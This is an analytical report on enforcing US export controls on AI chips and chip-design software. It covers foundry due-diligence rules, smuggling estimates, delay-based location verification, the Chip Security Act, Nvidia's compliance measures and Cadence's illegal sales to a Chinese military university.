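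Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC had made chips for Sophgo that matched the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American authorities. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made for Sophgo and when it had shipped them. Its stock records could have balanced even though the chips went to a company that was not allowed to have them. The mistake was about who the real customer was and what the design was for, which stock counts don't record.

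The teardown was independent of every company in the chain, and it relied on the pattern of circuits in the chip, which is much harder to move than a sticker. The pattern comes from the design and the manufacturing process, and an analyst can recognise it under a microscope. But somebody first had to obtain one of Huawei's processors, and by then Huawei was already using the chips in a product. A teardown also identifies only one chip and cannot show how many others exist.

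The quantity therefore has to be estimated from other evidence. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, put it at more than two million dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into processors. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies, so two million dies could make at most a million of those processors.

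### The duties on foundries

In January 2025, about three months after the discovery, the United States gave foundries new duties. BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and intended use to foundries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. A foundry could misclassify a chip for export by believing such a designer, much as NASA had misclassified the couplers by relying on a manufacturer's error. BIS said the rule also responded to public requests for more guidance on due diligence.

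The rule covers logic chips, which process data, made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of such processes. A foundry or packaging company that exports one must now presume that it is a controlled chip for data centres and therefore needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains how to overcome the presumption.

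| Condition | Who vouches for the chip | What they certify |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for an "authorised" one | The designer | The chip's performance is below the controlled level |
| The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | The foundry | The finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
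| A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip | The packaging company | The same |

The transistor limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors rely on, at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The transistor limit is the strongest part of the scheme because it depends less on the customer's word. A designer could describe an AI processor as something else, but the foundry can estimate the transistor count from the size of the die and the transistor density of its own process. The limit applies to the finished package, so a designer cannot avoid it by ordering several small dies and asking an approved company to join them.

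Certification by the designer is weaker, and its value depends on how carefully BIS decides whom to trust. To gain approval, a designer must give BIS details of its ownership and products and agree to on-site reviews. Authorised designers faced an easier test at first: they had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a country on one of two American lists, have no base or parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and be willing to provide information that the foundry would report to BIS every quarter. Since April 2026 they have also had to apply for full approval, and they lose their authorised status 180 days after applying.

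The rule also gives foundries a form for vetting customers. PRIA's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*, a summary of the rule, explains that the form covers the customer's legitimacy and whether it appears on a government blacklist, and that an unresolved "yes" to any question is a warning sign. The foundry must then inquire further before going ahead. This may catch a careless front company, but one with a clean history and plausible documents could still pass.

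As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified as an authorised designer. If these rules had been in force earlier and BIS had not approved Sophgo by name, TSMC would have needed a licence or a certified transistor count below the limit. TSMC could have estimated the count without knowing anything about Huawei. The rules would still have done little to trace smaller chips after they left the factory.

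In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes narrower options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), certain advanced chips from such designers now need a licence to go anywhere in the world. The change also affects some legitimate firms, such as designers headquartered in Israel, which cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

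### New rules for intermediaries and data centres

The same rule covers countries through which servers might reach China. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, shipments to qualifying US-headquartered recipients are also exempt if the exporter reports them.

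A licence review might have helped with Company-1, particularly if the official had asked how the company could use so many machines. But while the new requirement adds a reviewer who is more independent than Supermicro's compliance team, it doesn't necessarily give that reviewer independent evidence. An official who received the same false leases and end-user papers as the compliance team could have reached the same wrong answer.

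BIS also addressed the remote use of AI chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and an inspector there would still find every server in place, working and correctly labelled. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing power above a threshold to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 760 H100 chips by Nvidia's published figures.

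The requirement can begin after delivery. A data centre that takes on enough Chinese customers two years after buying the chips needs permission for the change of use, even though it has not moved anything. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work between two linked buildings.

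To detect such a change, an exporter needs information about its customer's customers. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks who its users are and who owns them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. This gives chip sellers a good reason to write reporting duties into their contracts. But the information still comes from the data centre, and a dishonest operator could hide a Chinese user behind a company in another country.

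### How many chips were smuggled

No authority has counted the AI chips smuggled to China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. Its researchers worked from indirect evidence, including press reports about smuggling networks. Such evidence misses smugglers whom no reporter has found, and researchers may count the same chips more than once if several dealers offer them for sale.

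The New York indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers were shipped within a few weeks in 2025. If a server cost about $40,000 for each AI chip inside it, that would be nearly 13,000 chips, more than the low end of the estimated range for all of 2024. Shipments in 2025 do not test the 2024 estimate directly, but they make its lowest figures look less likely. The estimate covers smuggled chips and excludes the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

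Nvidia has disputed that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 its co-founder Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and argued that Nvidia's systems were too large and heavy to smuggle easily. The defendants in New York, however, allegedly used a logistics company and unmarked boxes to move servers. After the indictment, an Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Gerut called diversion "a losing proposition" and the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective".

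Nvidia may truly have had no evidence of diversion. Patel reports that the company has repeatedly said it cannot see diversion once hardware leaves authorised channels. If that is true, Nvidia's lack of evidence is of little use for estimating how many chips reached China, because the company would have had none whether smugglers moved 10,000 chips or 200,000.

People inside a smuggling operation know more than any of these outside observers. In the prosecutors' account, the scheme needed people to supply thousands of replicas, repack the servers and arrange their transport to China, and any of them could have revealed what the labels concealed. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to encourage such reports by rewarding whistleblowers. A reward could persuade a warehouse worker or a junior salesperson to take the risk, and their report might arrive months before the next audit. It would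 be less persuasive to someone who earned more from the smuggling than an informant could expect to receive.

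## Checking from a distance where a chip is

Smugglers can remove a server's serial number, but each modern AI chip also has a unique secret cryptographic key built into it. The chip can use this key to sign a message, which proves which chip it is. Location verification combines that signature with a time measurement to establish roughly where the chip is, without a site visit. If it works, the developer no longer has to rely on a customer's paperwork or on the people who show auditors around the warehouse.

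### How a delay limits distance

The usual method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number it has never used before, so that nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier reply. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

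No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply cannot have come from far away. The signal has to make the trip in both directions, which gives

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request. The signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre, or 1,500 if it travelled at the vacuum speed. The nearest part of China, leaving aside the reefs it occupies in the South China Sea, is the south coast of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but it isn't in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China.

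| Reply reaches Singapore after | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km | No |

The speed of light in a vacuum is the safer figure to use, because radio and laser links carry signals at close to that speed and a well-funded smuggler could rent such a link.

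A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A reply that takes 100 milliseconds could come from Beijing, or from a building across the street with a congested network. A chip that doesn't answer at all may be in China, under repair or behind a badly configured firewall. The method can therefore show that a chip hasn't been diverted, but it can't prove that one has.

A smuggler could not make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia by relaying the challenge through an ordinary computer there. The computer would have to forward the challenge to the chip and return its signed answer, and the extra travel time would make the chip look farther away than the computer.

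Signing also takes time, probably less than a millisecond according to the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The post suggests measuring the travel time separately by sending an ordinary ping (an empty message that needs no signature) to the site where the chip should be. If the signed replies take much longer than the pings, the chip may be somewhere else. An uncorrected millisecond adds only 100 kilometres to the limit at fibre speed, which hardly matters in Singapore. But Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the whole exchange would have to finish within 1.4 milliseconds, and signing could use up most of that.

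Operators would therefore need landmarks very close to data centres near China, but could manage with fewer in Brazil or Europe. Using several servers can also narrow down the chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that each server's measurement defines a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the idea to Apple's Find My feature. This slightly overstates the method, because Find My shows a position on a map, while a delay gives only a maximum distance.

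Satellite navigation would be more precise, but GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* mentions satellite services that are harder to fake, including an authenticated version of Europe's Galileo, though some defences might also need a secure clock near the chip.

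### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports that they used servers from Google's commercial cloud as landmarks, so they did not have to build their own. It gives no figure for the error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the prototype "rudimentary", but says Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing location verification on the same principle, with its own servers as landmarks.

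The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can take part in the exchange. The upper limit on distance hardly needs testing, since it follows from the speed of light. A larger trial would have to measure how often chips that are where they should be reply quickly enough, in busy data centres and over ordinary networks. If one in a hundred of these chips regularly failed, the false alarms could make the few real ones hard to spot.

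Cost is a smaller obstacle, although the estimates disagree. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favoured delay-based schemes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Brass and Aarne put setup and maintenance at under $1 million over several years, with "several dozen" landmarks. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest figure is about 2.5 per cent of the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Borrowing cloud servers, as the demonstration did, would reduce the cost.

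Because someone could steal a chip's key, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each graphics processor (GPU) by a hardware fingerprint instead. No two chips are made exactly alike, and the small physical differences may be enough to tell them apart. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

The words "up to" and "small-scale" are important limits on this claim. If a method makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be around 1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000 chips. The trait would also have to stay stable as a chip ages and heats up, and be hard for another machine to imitate. If the response were the same every time, a smuggler could record it once and play it back. Fingerprinting is a promising answer to key theft, but it needs more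 work than the delay method before anyone could rely on it.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection, so the check can't show whether boxed servers in a shipping container or warehouse are going to a lawful customer or to Shenzhen. This is a problem because smugglers often move new servers before anyone has used them.

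A contract could partly fix this by setting a deadline for the first reply. Suppose Supermicro had required every server it sold to Company-1 to respond from Southeast Asia within 60 days. The machines that allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025 would have missed the deadline by mid-July, before the auditors saw replicas in August. The replicas did not work, so they could not have responded. Company-1 could still have claimed to be waiting for data-centre space, but Supermicro would have had a reason to ask for proof and to stop selling until it got some.

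The operator also has to know which chips should respond, and from where. A chip missing from the register can go years without responding and raise no alarm. American inspectors in Ukraine had the same difficulty when baseline records were missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a possible remedy, a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory until it is destroyed, and compares this to nuclear material accounting. That accounting has also had gaps, since the agencies could not locate a large amount of American uranium.

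Key theft is more dangerous than a chip that fails to respond, because it makes a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be. The method locates the key rather than the chip itself, so if a smuggler copies the key out of a chip in Malaysia, a small computer there can sign every challenge on time while the chip runs in China. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access, which a customer has, may be able to do this. But each chip has a different key, so smuggling 10,000 chips would take 10,000 extractions unless the smuggler finds a shortcut that works on all of them. The method is therefore more useful against bulk smuggling than against a determined government that wants a few hundred chips.

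Location verification also does little about remote use, the subject of the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule. It can confirm that a rented chip is still in its data centre, but somebody still has to check the data centre's customers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports compulsory location checks but concedes that location data alone cannot fully determine how someone uses a chip. It wants the government to look at who owns the data centre and how the centre controls access to its machines as well.

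### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require such checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate. Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those who introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in late March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

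Reports of what the committee approved differ slightly. Asianet Newsable, relaying a release from the House select committee on China, reported that the Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place. ZDNet Korea reported that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and accepts some existing security practices.

Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the committee's version of the act at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that version, Commerce must require, within a year of the act becoming law, that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify, as far as practicable, whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also qualify.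 Commerce decides which to require, so an exporter might comply fully without any of its chips responding to a ping.

This choice matters more than anything else in the bill. If Commerce settles for audits, the new law will rely on the same kind of inspection that the Supermicro defendants allegedly tried to cheat. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with enough warning can move things before the auditors arrive. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the quoted passage does not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

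The bill also requires Commerce to write a rule within a year on reports to BIS. A report would be due when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern and a reasonable time for repairs has passed, or when there is evidence of tampering or spoofing. This suits the delay method well, because a missing reply does not show where a chip is but could still oblige the exporter to find out and tell the government.

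The rule could also produce many reports. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 99.9 per cent of the chips confirmed their location in a given month, BIS would still receive reports on the other 1,000. The Atlantic Council noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

Some of the deadlines are longer than in the first draft. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms. It would now have a year, a change Rehman assumes came from industry pressure. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the law were enacted in December 2026, those stronger requirements might not come until December 2030. Commerce could move faster, but ZDNet Korea reports that it can also waive some of the rules if it thinks they would harm American competitiveness. A central record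 of where every exported chip is and who uses it would supply the missing baseline, but it is optional.

By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators had kept the choice between the two methods.

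### Feasibility, trust and China's objections

Supporters mainly point to the weakness of the present system. The Atlantic Council wrote that end-use inspections had historically covered less than 1 per cent of goods, whereas an automated check could reach every chip that is online. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that chips leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The council accepts that BIS would need more people to deal with the data. Inspectors would travel much less, but they would have to find out why many chips had not responded.

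The chip industry replied that the technology was not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

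But the basic version does not seem to need a new design. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sensibly distinguishes software-based delay checks, which it rates as possible in the near term, from hardware with strong resistance to tampering, which it rates as still requiring research. The industry's objection is much stronger against tamper-resistant hardware than against software-based delay checks.

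Nvidia may have privately agreed that chip tracking is feasible. Foster, who sits on the House science committee and has worked with the company on the technical questions, told MIT Technology Review that its representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm this. His account is thin evidence on its own, but it fits fairly well with what Nvidia did two and a half weeks later.

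Foster's account does not cover cost, which also affects feasibility. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that pinging was the cheapest of the bill's options, and that MIT Technology Review considered it the hardest to evade. If both are right, an exporter has little reason to prefer audits or written declarations, unless it would rather not know where its chips are or fears what its customers would think.

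The more serious commercial argument is that buyers may turn to foreign chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to control commercial satellites as munitions, and says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

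The satellite case is a real warning about heavy licensing, but it applies only loosely to the Chip Security Act. The act mainly adds a check on chips that the buyer may lawfully have, and Huawei's sales inside China are weak evidence of whether a data centre in Malaysia would reject an Nvidia chip because it answers pings. The article gives no examples of customers who switched suppliers over tracking, which would be better evidence.

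In 2025, after the bill appeared, China's authorities also questioned whether Nvidia's processors were secure. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors, and argued that both were a bad idea. Transformer points out that delay-based checks need neither. The landmark records which chip replied and how quickly, but receives no information about the data the chip is processing. The act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip either.

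Buyers may still worry about what comes next, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. A government that could withhold the licence could presumably stop the chip from working as intended. Nvidia can truthfully tell foreign customers that location verification is not a kill switch, but it can't promise that Congress won't require more.

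### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling. In early October 2026 the company was still playing down the problem. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

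On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress that week.

The software uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to read operating data and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software supports the last three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, but includes cryptographic proof of identity only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, Nvidia would rely more heavily on data from the customer's server, which a dishonest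 customer could falsify.

The requirement is hard to judge because Nvidia has not explained how the tool will establish location during an audit. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that the starting date, the chips covered and the consequences of refusing are also unknown. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, which is fewer than the middle estimate of 140,000 that smugglers took to China in 2024. The two groups probably overlap very little, because until November the customers using the tool had presumably chosen to, and a company planning to resell its servers to China would have been unlikely to volunteer.

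Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The visits complement the software because a visitor can see machines that are switched off, while the software can check machines between visits.

Huang acknowledged the smuggling on 3 December, after saying in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) quotes him telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips ended up with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

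This explains well why sales records fail, but it is a poor argument against location checks. A landmark server works the same way however many companies handled a chip on its way to a data centre. The check would not reveal who diverted the chip, but Nvidia could use it to see which machines had stopped responding, and investigators could start from there.

Someone at Nvidia then has to act on the result of the location check. The company is creating a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*. Two other security executives will report to Huang, and Infobae relays a concern from Reuters that this concentrates power in the chief executive. The concern has a concrete basis, because Huang testified that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, the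 blacklisted cloud company, and had not reported it to the board. He denied sharing sensitive company information with her and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to Huang, somebody had obstructed inspections of some shipments, and Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, then added Megaspeed to a list of customers the company would not sell to. The Los Angeles Times dates the listing to the summer of 2025. Nvidia did not need to know where the chips were to stop the sales. It would face much the same choice if a neocloud refused to install Fleet Intelligence or if the neocloud's chips sent no data for months, and it has not yet said whether it would stop selling to that customer too.

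## Chip-design software sold by Cadence to a Chinese military university

When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the chips Megaspeed already had kept working. A software vendor can sometimes disable what it has already sold, because many commercial programs run only while the vendor keeps renewing the license. The vendor also hears from customers when they download a new version or ask for help. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design tools, had both advantages, but it still did business with a Chinese military university for more than five years after the United States restricted exports to the university.

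### The customer called CSCC

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, answers to China's Central Military Commission. On 18 February 2015 the US Commerce Department put NUDT on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for using American parts in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believe support simulations of nuclear explosions. From then on, Cadence needed a licence to send the university anything subject to Commerce's export rules, but never applied for one.

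Cadence's Chinese subsidiary began selling to a customer named Central South CAD Center (CSCC) in 2002. The subsidiary's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the campus of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued in July 2025, lists 55 illegal exports and one attempted illegal export to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020.

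| What the subsidiary supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware lent, with related software | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Ready-made circuit designs | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software sold separately | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Total | 56 | $45.3 million |

The hardware included machines that imitate a chip so that engineers can test a design before it is manufactured. Software sold separately made up less than 6 per cent of the value. This makes the case an easier test of tracking than a sale of software alone, because the machines needed delivery, installation and repair, each of which left records.

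On 28 July 2025 prosecutors announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The criminal penalties were $117.8 million and Commerce's civil penalty was $95.3 million. Because each department gave credit for money paid to the other, the total was just over $140 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence accepted the facts in both settlements, so this account is more certain than the contested parts of the Supermicro indictment.

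### How vendors track software

A vendor of chip-design software usually delivers the program and the permission to run it separately. The customer tells the vendor which machine will run the program, often by giving the number of its network card. The vendor sends back a licence key, a small signed file that lists the machine, the programs it may run and the expiry date. The program checks the key each time it starts, and can do this on the customer's computer without contacting the vendor.

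Larger customers often buy a pool of shared licences instead. A licence server on their network assigns one to each person who opens the program and frees it when they close it. If the customer has bought 20 licences and all are in use, a 21st person can't open the program until someone else closes it. Some programs also send usage reports to the vendor over the internet.

| Record | What the vendor can learn | What the vendor can miss |
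|---|---|---|
| Licence key | The machine that the customer named and the person who received the key | Who uses the machine, and where it is |
| Licence server log | User names, machines, times and the number of people using the program | Everything, if the customer keeps the log to itself |
| Download account | Email address, network address, file and time | The person behind the account, and any later copies |
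| Support record | Who asked for help, and often the site | Users who never ask |
| Usage report | Machine, network address, version and time | Use on a disconnected network |

These methods are all fairly easy to evade, so the records are most reliable for customers who aren't trying to hide. A user can change the number that a network card reports, which is much easier than extracting the secret key from an AI chip. Anyone can route a download through another country so that the network address shows the wrong location. A skilled programmer may also be able to alter a copy of the software so that it no longer checks for a key or sends reports.

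### What Cadence's records already showed

NUDT's staff made little effort to hide their connection to CSCC. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary emailed licence keys for CSCC's contract to NUDT email addresses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). Cadence's support database listed NUDT professors as contacts for CSCC, and two senior sales managers received weekly reports about technical support for the university. NUDT staff downloaded software and circuit designs from Cadence's portals. Other people downloaded CSCC's purchases through accounts registered with email addresses at Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe machines.

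The hardware provided even clearer evidence. Cadence delivered machines to campus addresses that did not match those on CSCC's purchase orders, and in May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate. One technician called the site a "military based campus". Another noted that the site had no email or internet access, so programs running there could not have sent usage reports to Cadence.

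The email addresses were therefore the most useful evidence. Some of the university's people used free email accounts, and if all of them had, the keys and download accounts would have revealed much less.

Searching Cadence's database for email addresses belonging to blacklisted organisations would have revealed the connection between CSCC and NUDT. Checking the customer's name against the Entity List would have missed it before June 2022, when Commerce added CSCC as an alias for NUDT. An exact search for the two Deya Road addresses that Commerce listed for the university in 2019 would also have missed it, because the street name was misspelt in Cadence's database.

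### Why Cadence did not act sooner

Some of the employees who knew that the customer CSCC was NUDT hid the connection. Cadence's export control officer had told staff on the day of the listing that sales to NUDT would now need licences. Three months later the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the account's salesperson wrote to an NUDT professor that future projects could continue under CSCC's name or any other. In 2019 a sales director had an employee recall a weekly email that connected CSCC with the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

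Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer. The officer trained sales staff to report warning signs, including customers with links to the Chinese military, but the company was relying on salespeople to report their own customers. NASA contracts that required contractors to report their own breaches had the same weakness. The salesperson also had a strong reason to keep quiet, because almost half of that person's pay in 2020 was commission that may have come from CSCC. Money is a weaker explanation for three more senior colleagues, because such commission made up less than 1.5 per cent of their pay.

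Despite the concealment in China, managers elsewhere were told of CSCC's link to the TianHe supercomputer. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region told a senior vice president that CSCC made chips for it. In June 2017 he told another senior vice president that CSCC was the "design arm" of TianHe's maker, and the reply began, "Cool. We can meet their needs." Commerce had publicly cited the TianHe machines as its reason for blacklisting NUDT. The two senior vice presidents may not have known this, but a compliance officer who saw the emails would have had good reason to investigate.

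In April 2020 a credit manager on the finance staff reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts. A finance vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, which was a reasonable way to judge whether CSCC would pay but didn't establish who it was. The subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million worth of goods.

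Cadence asked once, in January 2019, for a letter from CSCC confirming that no prohibited user was involved. About $30.8 million, or two-thirds, of the illegal exports came after that request. A letter from the customer was weak evidence in any case, for the same reason that Company-1's end-user papers were.

The link came to light in mid-2020, when Commerce changed its rules on military users and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained the university email addresses and showed the installations on campus. Cadence stopped doing business with CSCC around 10 September 2020.

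This review is the best evidence that Cadence's main failure was not using the information it had. The compliance staff needed no inspection in China or new tracking technology. Cadence had also failed to collect some information, above all independent proof that CSCC was a real company, but its credit staff knew this proof was missing and did not pursue it. If somebody outside the sales team had run the same search in 2015, it might well have prevented most of the exports.

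### The transfer to Phytium

Within weeks of dropping CSCC, Cadence began moving its contracts to Phytium, which was not yet on the Entity List. This time the company's lawyers knew about the university. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was legally separate from NUDT, obtained addresses not associated with the university, and had Phytium sign a promise to keep the products away from blacklisted organisations.

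These checks showed that Phytium was a separate company, but they did not show that different people would use the software. CSCC's head had written to a Cadence executive in early October that CSCC was effectively Phytium, and Cadence's deputy general counsel wrote the next month that "we also know they are related". Commerce's rules bar a company from transferring an item that it knows was exported illegally, so Phytium's own legal status did not determine whether the transfer was allowed.

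The software was easy to move. An engineering director explained that he would reassign CSCC's entries in Cadence's system to Phytium and replace the contacts. Cadence transferred software and circuit designs between November 2020 and February 2021, which required no physical shipment or customs declaration. However, an employee who priced moving nine machines to a new laboratory warned that it would take "huge" resources from Cadence. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, before it had moved any hardware.

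The Bureau of Industry and Security attributes that decision to Cadence's internal compliance review. Cadence may also have had another reason, because it had received a subpoena from the bureau in about February. Commerce blacklisted Phytium eight days after Cadence stopped.

Cadence's annual stock audit also went wrong during the transfer. In January 2021 a materials manager prepared separate letters for CSCC and Phytium, but told colleagues they were "the same customer". Both letters went to the same NUDT professor. If he had confirmed the lists, the records for both companies could have balanced based only on confirmation from someone at the blacklisted university.

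### Withdrawing a licence from a distance

Cadence had more success cutting off three other blacklisted customers: the Russian chipmaker Mikron and the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. But a gap in its controls let them continue to download its software after Commerce had listed them.

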